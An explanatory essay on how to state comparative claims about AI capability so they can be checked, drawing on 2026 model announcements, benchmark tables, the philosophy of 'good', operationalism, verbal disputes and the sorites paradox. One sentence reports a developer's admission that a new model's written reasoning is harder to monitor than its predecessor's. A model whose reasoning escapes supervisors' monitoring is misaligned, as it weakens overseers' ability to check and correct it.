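# How to make comparative claims about AI capability precise enough to be true or false

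## What a comparative claim about AI capability says

A comparative claim about AI capability is a statement that one AI system has more of some ability than another, or the same amount. Such claims accompany nearly every new large language model (a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer). Most take one of three forms: "A is better than B", "A is the most capable model", or "A matches B on most work". An example of each appeared in the autumn of 2026.

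In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The headline of International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeated the company's claim that Astra "beats Claude Fable 5.2", a model from Anthropic. According to the article, Astra led by 5.5 percentage points on one test of multi-step assignments, Agents' Last Exam, when scored with partial credit. Someone who reads only "beats" could just as well take it to mean that Astra is better at programming, or better overall. The last reading conflicts with a ranking published the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which placed Astra second to Fable 5.2 overall.

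In September, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (an aligned model is one that does what the people responsible for it intend). A table on the same page gives scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one number. Astra scores 61.2, behind three Anthropic models with 65.7, 63.1 and 62.1. It leads by a wide margin in other rows, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where it scores 97.6% against 87.8%. The superlative therefore isn't plainly false, but it compares Astra with every rival at once, and a reader can't tell which rivals OpenAI counted or why strength in mathematics should outweigh a lower overall score. Anthropic made a narrower comparison when it called its Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, since the company can list every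 model it has trained.

Also in September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described a new model that performs "at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". The published scores are better than that claim. In the table in ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表 40％低コストになり、OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」を一部で上回る*, Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on all nine tests. On the eight with percentage scores, the lead ranges from 0.6 points (reading charts) to 10.6 (programming at the command line). Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the two models differ less in real use than on the tests. "At the level of" is therefore a claim about real use, but it comes with no figure for how far apart two models may be and still count as level. "Most work" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most of the money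 people pay for work.

Developers make comparative claims to win customers and to justify how they handle a new model's risks. Evaluators, the companies and institutes that test other people's models, publish rankings that buyers use to choose models. Regulators need comparisons to decide which models should be subject to stricter requirements. Forecasters estimate the pace of progress from the gaps between successive models, and governments and investors plan around the forecast dates.

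### Models, systems and scores

Strictly, a model is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output. What people use is a system, which is the model together with its instructions, its tools and any filters the developer has put around it. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two systems share one model, and Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Mythos does better than Fable at finding security flaws, that is a difference between two systems built on the same model.

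A single test score can reflect answers from two models. When evaluators tested the earlier Fable 5, filters screened each prompt first. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in some of Anthropic's own applications, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts in Fable's place.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running one on a modern model usually requires a harness, the software that feeds the model its task, manages its memory and runs its actions. The harness can change the score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 63 to 99 with a change of adapter. The company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, highlights this difference. It accepts both figures as legitimate and objects only to quoting either without its configuration, which seems right. Test conditions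 are everything besides the model that affects the score: prompt, tools, harness, budget, and the effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers.

Operationalisation means turning a concept, such as "mathematical ability", into something that people can observe and score. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a simple example. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can do maths picks a task, multiplying three-digit numbers, and writes 1,000 such problems. She then needs a metric, a way to summarise the answers in one score. She could use accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right, or mean error, the average distance between the model's answer and the true product.

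Her choice can decide the comparison. Suppose model A gets 900 of the 1,000 products right but misses the other 100 by 100,000 each, while model B gets 800 right and misses the rest by 10 each. A has the higher accuracy, 90% against 80%, but B has the smaller mean error, 2 against 10,000. Someone who wants exact products should prefer A, and someone who wants estimates for a budget should prefer B, even if they agree on all these results.

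Both metrics record performance, which is what a system did on a given test under given conditions. Capability is what a system can reliably do when someone directs it at the task and conditions allow. People mostly care about capability but can only observe performance, so every capability claim involves an inference, which can fail in either direction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes models that succeed by a shortcut without having the ability being tested, and models that fail because of an incidental demand of the test. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure might come from an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer.

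### "Capable" and "more capable than"

"Capable" is a gradable word, like "tall", because things can have more or less of the quality. Such a word needs a threshold to be precise in its plain form, but only an ordering in its comparative form. For example, we can decide whether Maria is taller than Ana by ordering people by height, without setting a height above which people count as tall.

Researchers who define capability formally run into the threshold at once. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) a model $M$ has a capability when

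$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[\, m(M; q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

Here $q$ is a question from some population of questions $Q$, $p$ is a way of prompting the model from a population $P_M$, and $m$ is the score for the answer. The definition requires that the average score stay significantly above a baseline $\tau$ and that small rewordings not change the result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets the threshold on the single task instead. A model reliably solves a task if its probability of success, within a limit on computation, is at least $\delta$. The list of things the model "can do" would be much shorter with $\delta = 0.99$ than with $\delta = 0.5$.

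The comparative form avoids this choice because $\tau$ doesn't appear in the formula. A is more capable than B if A's average is higher than B's. We still have to settle what "capable" means, since which model has the higher average can depend on what we average over.

That works for height because height is one quantity and everybody measures it in much the same way. For capability, removing $\tau$ still leaves $Q$, $P_M$ and $m$. The multiplication example showed what changing $m$ can do. For $Q$, suppose model A scores 80% on programming tasks and 40% on legal tasks, while model B scores 60% on both. If 70% of the questions are about programming, A averages 68% and B averages 60%. If 30% are, A averages 52% and B still averages 60%. With an even split, they tie. Even without a threshold, the order of the two models depends entirely on the mix of questions, which "more capable" does not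 specify. The subscript in $P_M$ also allows a different population of prompts for each model, so a difference in averages could be partly a difference in prompting.

The two forms are also logically independent. On AutomationBench, a test of routine business workflows, OpenAI lists 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better, but someone who wants a workflow to run unattended may well call neither model capable. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract puzzles, the same two models scored 98.5% and 97.5%. Both clear any threshold anyone would seriously propose, and the order between them probably doesn't matter.

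Claims of equality ("matches", "on a par with") also need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the parties agree in advance is too small to matter, because two systems almost never get exactly the same score.

### The full form of a claim

A complete comparative claim specifies eight things. The right-hand column lists them for OpenAI's November claim about Astra and Fable, using details from International Business Times UK.

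| Place | What goes there | "Astra beats Fable" |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The exact versions, with their safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Ability | What the claim is about | Completing professional assignments with several steps |
| Tasks | The items that stand for the ability | Agents' Last Exam: 122 tasks for Astra, 113 for Fable |
| Conditions | Prompt, tools, harness, effort, budget | Effort "xhigh" for Astra, maximum for Fable; harness not given |
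| Score | The metric | Partial credit |
| Difference | How much better, in what unit | 5.5 percentage points |
| Certainty | How likely a repeat would give the same order | Not given |
| Combination | How several abilities become one ranking | Not needed for one benchmark, but needed for "beats" without qualification |

The numbers of tasks differ because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. The claim is fairly well documented by the standards of the field, but it still has gaps. Context often fills a place that the claim leaves unstated. For example, two programmers discussing which model is better usually mean better at programming. Problems arise when other readers fill the place differently, or when nobody has filled it and so no result could count against the claim.

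A comparative claim needs more than a product name to identify each system. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), examined the comparison with GPT-4 that Anthropic published when it launched Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released newer versions under the same family name. Opus scored lower than one of these, GPT-4 Turbo, on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan, who had used all these models, still thought Claude 3 was slightly better overall, but he objected that the published comparison did not establish this.

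Which ability is being compared matters just as much. In the detailed results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and on a first robotics test that is still easy (79 to 75), but behind on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. It did no better than its predecessor on programming.

A model's lead can disappear when the test conditions change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 65 points. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting. At "xhigh", which he considers the more reasonable choice, the leading models tie at 62.

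Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described a lead of one index point over Claude Opus 5.5 as "narrowly beating" it. That phrase could be used whether the one-point lead is a real difference or noise.

People most often leave out how test results are combined, because a word like "overall" seems to cover it. In OpenAI's September table, which used version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to Tom's Hardware. The most likely reason for the reversal is a change in the index's tests, since both models kept their names and version numbers. A different combined benchmark can also produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206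 tasks, even though they found it bad at software engineering. They chose eleven fields in which they expect AI to matter most, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, began its risk assessment by stating that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, so it could apply part of that judgement to Opus 5, alongside separate evidence about how Opus 5 behaves. In OpenAI's table from September, Opus 5 is well below Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (73.2% to 87.8%), well above it on Agents' Last Exam (55.5% to 48.7%), and one point above it on the Intelligence Index. Whether Anthropic's statement was true depends on how one weighs mathematics against professional assignments,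 and on whether one index point is enough to make a model "more capable".

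## How comparative claims become empty or trivially true

Some comparative claims give people nothing to argue about because they are trivially true or empty. A claim is trivially true if it is so weak that almost any two systems would satisfy it, and empty if the person making it would accept no result as evidence against it. People can at least argue about whether Opus 5 is "more capable overall" than Fable 5, since they know which scores are relevant. Trivially true and empty claims are hard to spot because they look like ordinary findings, and most would need only small changes to become precise claims worth checking.

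### Better at what?

"GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1" doesn't specify what Astra is better at. The philosopher Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that "good" needs this kind of specification. He contrasted it with "red". "This is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car", which two people can establish separately. If one of them sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car this way, because nobody can find out that it is good separately from finding out that it is a car. The noun sets the standard for "good", as it does for "big", which is why a big flea is not a big animal.

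This doesn't make "good" ambiguous. Geach compares it to "the square of". There is no single number we can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number's square is fixed. In the same way, "good" has a definite meaning once it is attached to a suitable noun. He thought "thing" and "event" were too empty to set any standard, and "model" is not much better. On his view, someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means. We can tell from the term "chess program" what the program should be good at, but we can't do the same with "language model", because people use language models to write software, check contracts and prove theorems.

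The philosopher Thomson (1999) made a broader version of the point in *Goodness and Advice*. She concluded that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good at chess, good for Alfred, good for use in making cheesecake, or good to taste. She argued that St. Francis was good because he was just and kind, while chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had a single property of goodness, we could ask which had more of it, but "Was St. Francis better than chocolate?" makes no sense.

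A company that can afford only one of two language models has to compare them, and it does so by what it needs. It is asking which model is better for this company, so it is comparing them in a particular respect.

If a claim that one model is more capable than another doesn't say in what respect, a reader has two obvious ways to complete it. Let $s_i(A)$ be how well model $A$ does at ability $i$.

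$$\text{Weak reading: } s_i(A) > s_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

$$\text{Strong reading: } s_i(A) > s_i(B) \text{ for every } i$$

The results for Astra and Fable 5.1 illustrate both problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested both models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Astra solved two problems and Fable 5.1 solved none. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, OpenAI lists Astra at 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

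"Astra is better than Fable 5.1" and "Fable 5.1 is better than Astra" are both true on the weak reading and both false on the strong one. We should expect the same of most pairs of rival models. Suppose there are ten abilities and a separate coin toss decides which model is ahead in each. The chance that Astra is ahead in all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that each model is ahead in at least one is 99.8%.

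Abilities are more correlated than coin tosses, so one model sometimes does beat another on every test in a set. Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every row of OpenAI's table that has a score for both. Even so, the claim that Astra is better at everything holds only for the rows OpenAI chose. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which matters to anyone supervising Astra.

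Swapping the names in a comparative claim shows whether it is empty. If "Fable 5.1 is better than Astra" is as easy to defend as "Astra is better than Fable 5.1", the writer needs to specify in what respect one is better.

A comparison can specify how one model is better and still claim more than the evidence supports. "Astra can solve research problems that Fable can't" goes beyond the Erdős result, because Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each problem. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra in August, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Fable worked from a generic prompt without internet access. Nobody has compared the two models' attempts on equal terms, but the report is a good reason not to infer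 that a model can't solve a problem because it didn't.

### The test score as the definition

A comparative claim can specify the ability being compared and still be trivial, if the speaker defines that ability as the score on a test. "Astra is better at research mathematics than Fable 5.1" is an interesting claim if the results on the 68 Erdős problems are evidence for it. But if "better at research mathematics" just means "solves more of these 68 problems", the claim only restates the results instead of drawing a conclusion from them.

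Some scientists have defended definitions of this kind on principle. The physicist P. W. Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length of a table is just what people do when they measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes the underlying intuition that we don't know what a concept means unless we have a way to measure it. Bridgman wanted to protect physics from the kind of mistake that seemed to have brought down Newton's theory, but according to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists took up his idea far more eagerly than physicists did.

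The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though out of context it sounds final. He also wished that psychologists had picked a technical term, because the ordinary word "intelligence" covers much more.

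Boring's article describes how the public misunderstood US Army tests that had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen. People took this to mean that adults had the minds of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure held only for what the tests tested, and that knowledge and skill presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some of the army's competent surgeons had scored low on the tests.

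One standard objection to the full doctrine is that if every set of operations defines its own concept, then two mathematics tests measure different things and can neither confirm nor contradict each other. We could not then use Astra's lead on the Erdős problems to predict results on any other set. Agreement between results would not be enough to show that two tests measure the same thing. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly could both read 37, but this would mean nothing without a concept that connects them.

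For AI, the most important objection to defining an ability as a test score is that people sometimes discover that a test is bad. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense by asking what "it" refers to in sentences about, for example, a tree that crashed through a roof. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences so that they no longer made sense. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that RoBERTa, an early language model, still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. Some of its original score must therefore have come from associations between words. Someone who defines common sense as the score can't say that the test measured it badly, because under that definition the score is always right.

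Even B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who insisted on observable behaviour, thought nobody could take Bridgman's "synonymous" literally. He added, in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, that no equally explicit and satisfactory replacement existed.

I think someone who claims that one model is better should be able to explain how we would find out. I also think a claim that only reports a score is fine. For example, "Astra solved 2 of these 68 problems at $300 each" could have been false, and other people can run the same test.

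To find out whether a speaker has defined an ability as a score on a test, one can ask whether the test could mismeasure that ability. If the speaker says it couldn't, by definition, then the name of the test can replace the name of the ability without changing the claim. The original sentence means only "Astra scores higher on FrontierMath Erdős."

### Definitions that move after the result

A comparative claim can also become empty if the speaker decides what its words mean only after seeing the result. Critics of AI have done this by raising the standard for intelligence. The founders of the field never agreed on a definition of intelligence, and Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that what counted as "intelligence" shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard. Companies are tempted to do the opposite and lower the standard until their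 model meets it.

In Epoch AI's test of Astra on 68 Erdős problems, "share of the problems solved" could mean 3%, 7% or 25%. Astra scored 3% on the official run, which cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems (7%) at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems anywhere had solved 17 (25%). Epoch AI kept Astra's score at 3% because it had defined the score as one attempt per problem within a fixed budget. For models whose prices are not yet public, it recalculates the costs later and counts a solution only if it would have cost at most $300.

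An ambiguous mathematical question also lets people choose its meaning after seeing the results. Part of Erdős problem 741, for example, asks about the "density" of a set without specifying which kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier AI system that proved the statement for one kind of density and disproved it for another, while a third version is still open. Anyone who chose the meaning afterwards could report a proof, a disproof or a failure. For the paper's benchmark, Bloom picked one version of each ambiguous question before any model had tried it.

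Choosing which attempts to count has the same effect. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions that companies announce as "a numerator without a denominator". If a company reports only that its model solved ten problems, we don't know whether the model tried twelve or a thousand. A rival with five solutions could have a higher success rate.

A definition can still change, and there is a decent case for changing this one. OpenAI's proof about another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. Its translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A rule that counts only Lean proofs may therefore underestimate a model's mathematical ability. But if Epoch AI decided to accept ordinary proofs, it would have to retest every model under the new rule, including those that scored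 zero.

A comparative claim can become trivially true when the speaker defines its terms to fit a result that is already known. To detect this, a reader can check whether the speaker published the definition before the result. If not, the reader can apply the new definition to older results, including those of rivals, and see whether the speaker accepts the conclusions.

### Hedges that excuse every counterexample

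In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI quotes the chief executive of Higgsfield AI, who says that Astra uses "up to 20% fewer tokens" than other models his company had tested. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and customers pay by the token.) Suppose that Astra used 20% fewer tokens on one of ten equally large workflows and 10% more on each of the other nine. It would use 7% more tokens overall, and "up to 20% fewer" would still be true. Taken literally, the phrase would be false only if Astra saved more than 20%, which would be a better result for OpenAI than the one it quoted.

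Two hedges can also make a claim empty if together they cover every possible outcome. According to the same announcement, when a user doesn't answer Astra's question, it "proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate" and waits for input on "consequential decisions". If Astra proceeds, a defender can call that appropriate, and if it waits, the defender can call the decision consequential. The claim would be testable if OpenAI listed the consequential decisions in advance, for example anything that spends money or deletes files.

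Hedging is often a sign of care, though. Epoch AI limits its conclusion about Astra to "in this scaffold, at this budget" (a scaffold is a harness). The budget is a number and the code is public, so another team could repeat the run, and a result of 10% would count against the claim. OpenAI notes in its table that every score is the highest at any effort setting. That qualification is also definite, but a reader who sees only the headline will miss it.

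A hedge narrows a comparative claim if it states a condition that others can check. But if the speaker can decide afterwards, case by case, what counts as an exception, the claim can't be shown false. "Most", "effectively", "in many cases" and "can" are suspicious unless a number or a list is attached.

### Agreeing on the facts and arguing about a word

Two people can accept every test result and still argue about which model is more intelligent. The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), illustrates this kind of dispute with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind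 it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. The same sentence can therefore lead to a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. If two analysts accept the same results, their dispute over "Astra is more intelligent than Fable 5.1" is probably verbal, but it isn't if they expect different results from the next test.

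A dictionary doesn't help much here. If both speakers use "go round" to mean whatever English speakers in general mean by it, then one of them is mistaken about English. Chalmers still counts their dispute as verbal in the broad sense, because correcting the mistake would teach them nothing about the squirrel. Likewise, we would learn nothing about Astra from a perfect definition of "intelligent".

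Nguyen applies this kind of diagnosis to a disagreement between the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton believes that today's language models are intelligent and understand language, while LeCun says AI systems are not even as smart as a household cat, because they can't plan or reason well and don't understand the world. Nguyen thinks the two have different facets of intelligence in mind, and that separate words for the facets would make the debate more precise. That is partly right, but whether a system can plan is a factual question, and LeCun could be wrong about it however we define "smart".

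Some arguments about words are worth having. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" has serious consequences, and words like "torture", which carry a judgement. *Disagreements* discusses the idea that people who seem to talk past each other may be negotiating which standard to use, which is a substantive question. The meaning of "capable" is also worth arguing about in the phrase "not more capable overall", from Anthropic's risk assessment of Opus 5, because it affects how much the assessment has to rely on the new tests.

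"Solved" is one such word. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Nobody would dispute the claim if "solved" meant finding a published solution and "unsolved" meant listed as open on the website. But readers took it to mean that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics, which was false.

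We can spot a verbal dispute by asking each side what it expects to observe. If their answers always match, they disagree only about the meaning of a word.

### Three tests, applied to Astra's announcement

The first test is to state the denial and ask whether any informed person would assert it. If nobody would, the claim is probably trivial, and if everybody would, it is plainly false. Take OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model:

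| Reading | Its denial | Who would assert the denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra comes first in some part of intelligence | Astra comes first in no part of it | Nobody who has seen its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Astra comes first in every part | Another model is ahead in at least one | Everybody, given Humanity's Last Exam |
| Astra comes first on a reasonable balance of abilities | Another model comes first on such a balance | Some people, citing the Intelligence Index |

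Only the last reading is worth arguing about, and OpenAI would have to specify the balance before anyone could settle whether it is true. The denial test shows only whether a claim is in dispute. Nobody would deny that Astra is better at mathematics than a model from 2019, but that claim isn't empty, because the 2019 model could have scored higher on a mathematics test.

The second test is to ban the disputed word. Chalmers calls this the method of elimination:

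1. Forbid both sides to use the word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose answer would at least partly settle the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

He offers it as a rule of thumb, with exceptions. We can try it on the heading "A step change in professional work" from OpenAI's announcement. A critic might call Astra's progress incremental, yet agree with OpenAI that Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, and that the score on BrowseComp, which tests finding information online, rose only from 90.4% to 91.5%. If both sides stopped using the phrase "step change", they might still disagree about whether firms can now hand over jobs that they couldn't give to Sol, or whether this release brought larger gains than the one before.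 Both questions are substantive, and each needs different evidence. If the two sides agree on those answers as well, they disagree only about whether to use the phrase "step change".

The third test is to name a result that would refute the claim. OpenAI also calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". One natural candidate is a rival's higher score on a respected programming test, and OpenAI's own table contains several. Astra comes first on three of the six programming rows, but Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead on both versions of FrontierCode (64.9% to 64.5% and 53.5% to 53.3%), and Claude Opus 5 leads the Coding Agent Index, 68.1 to 67.0.

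OpenAI could answer that "best" means best on average. On the five rows with a score for both, Astra averages 63.4 and Opus 5 averages 62.3. By that definition, the claim is true against Opus 5 and the other models in the table, at least if we are willing to average percentages with an index. But the announcement doesn't mention an average, and if OpenAI introduced one now, it would be choosing the definition after the result. For the next model, it could publish in advance the rule that "best" means the highest average on these six tests. The claim would then be false if any rival had a higher average.

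### When a loose claim still informs

People tell each other every day that one model is better than another, and they learn something from it, so one could object that all this is pedantic. Geach and Thomson both allow for such claims. Geach notes that "Seggie is good" may mean that Seggie is a good deer-stalker, if that is what the conversation is about. Thomson thinks the context has to make clear which way of being good the speaker means, and that otherwise the hearers cannot tell what is being claimed.

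When a programmer tells a colleague on the same project that Fable is better than Astra, the colleague can guess from context in what respect it is better and how large a difference would be worth mentioning. The remark is informative because the programmer would have recommended Astra if it had done better, and the colleague may know this. If the programmer wrote the same thing in an advertisement for Fable, it would be much less informative, because the advertisement would include it even if Astra had done better.

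A loose claim can work without a shared context if one model is so far ahead that nearly every way of making the claim precise gives the same answer. Chan thinks a large gap in benchmark scores is reasonable evidence that the higher-scoring model is better, but that differences in method and selective reporting often outweigh small gaps. "Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore fairly safe, while whether Astra is better than Fable 5.1 depends on the test.

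Even a true and specific claim that one model outperforms another can mislead people who have a different use in mind. In an example Chan gives from an earlier generation of models, Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 65%. PaLM did better in most categories, but GPT-3.5 was substantially better at programming and mathematics, and people now generally regard it as the better model for most purposes. Chan finds that companies' specific claims about benchmarks are almost always correct, while their headlines are often misleading. An announcement goes to programmers, lawyers, investors and regulators at once, so no single context determines what "better" means for all of them.

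## Giving a vague capability term a usable definition

A writer has to define a word when context doesn't make its meaning clear. "Reasoning" badly needs a definition, because companies sell "reasoning models" while researchers still disagree about whether language models reason at all. But a definition has to address the word's actual problem, and people often call a word vague when it is ambiguous or just general.

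### Ambiguous, general and vague words

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean a young person, or someone's son or daughter of any age. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning she intends. A word is general if one meaning covers many different things, as "child" covers both boys and girls. Generality is usually harmless, and a speaker can add detail when needed.

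A vague word has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. A sixteen-year-old, for example, may be a borderline child. A speaker can't settle the case just by intending "child" to mean "anyone under eighteen", because her intention doesn't change the word's literal meaning. According to the encyclopedia, someone who uses the word that way is taking a liberty with it for a special purpose.

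"Reasoning" has all of these features. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a technical sense from research on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which reasoning means producing intermediate text before the answer. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) sums up the usual definitions of the ordinary sense as thinking about something logically and systematically to make an inference. A model that writes incoherent text and then guesses the answer is reasoning only in the technical sense.

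Højer denies that language models reason in the ordinary sense, because their training doesn't guarantee logically consistent output. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the models could count as "fuzzy reasoners", which handle vague truth values instead of probabilities. This disagreement is worth having only if both sides use "reason" in the ordinary sense.

The word "reasoning" is general, since it covers proving theorems, arguing a legal case and planning a journey. Even if we restrict it to logic puzzles, it is still vague, because we haven't specified how many puzzles a model must solve before it "can reason".

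More testing resolves some unclear cases. If a model has solved seven of ten puzzles, we may hesitate to say it can reason because ten puzzles are too few. But if we know it solves exactly 700 of 1,000 and still can't decide, another thousand puzzles won't help.

### A series of slightly better models

Imagine 1,001 models, numbered from 0 to 1,000, where model $k$ solves exactly $k$ of the same 1,000 puzzles. Suppose everyone agrees that nothing except this score affects whether a model can reason. Model 0 clearly can't. One extra puzzle surely can't make the difference between a model that can't reason and one that can. Writing $R(k)$ for "model $k$ can reason", we get:

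$$\neg R(0)$$

$$\neg R(k) \rightarrow \neg R(k+1) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from 0 to 999}$$

$$\text{Therefore } \neg R(1000)$$

By this argument, a model that solves every puzzle can't reason. If we instead assume that such a model can reason and take away one puzzle at a time, we can "prove" that a model that solves none can reason.

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, who argued that no number of grains makes a heap. The obvious response is to reject the middle premise, but that means reasoning must begin at some number, so that, say, model 713 can reason but model 712 can't, which seems absurd too.

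A developer can make the same mistake in practice if it compares each new model only with the previous one. Suppose its policy requires a full safety review only when a model scores more than 2 points above its predecessor. After ten releases, each 1.5 points better than the last, the newest model is 15 points ahead of the last one reviewed. The developer could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one it fully reviewed. The second release would then be 3 points ahead and trigger a review.

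### What to do about the borderline cases

Supervaluationists start from the admissible sharpenings of a vague word, the precise meanings we could give it without misusing it. Suppose that any cutoff from 600 to 900 puzzles is an admissible sharpening of "can reason". A sentence is true if it is true at all these cutoffs, false if it is false at all of them, and otherwise neither. "Model 950 can reason" is true, "model 500 can reason" is false, and "model 700 can reason" is neither. This is close to the view in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that vagueness is a kind of ambiguity, in which one expression stands for many sharper meanings.

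On this account, "if model 650 can reason, so can model 700" is true even though both models are borderline, because any cutoff low enough to include 650 also includes 700. Comparisons are therefore safer than classifications, at least when a single score determines whether a model has the capability.

Supervaluationists reject the middle premise of the sorites because at every cutoff some model is the first to pass, though which model that is depends on the cutoff. Critics find it odd that "there is a first model that can reason" is true when it isn't true of any particular model. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe accepts such oddities because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Another problem is that the admissible range is itself vague, since nobody can explain why it should start at 600 rather than 599.

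Someone who accepts supervaluationism should publish the range of cutoffs and assert only what holds for every cutoff in that range. If she needs a single cutoff, she should say that she chose it.

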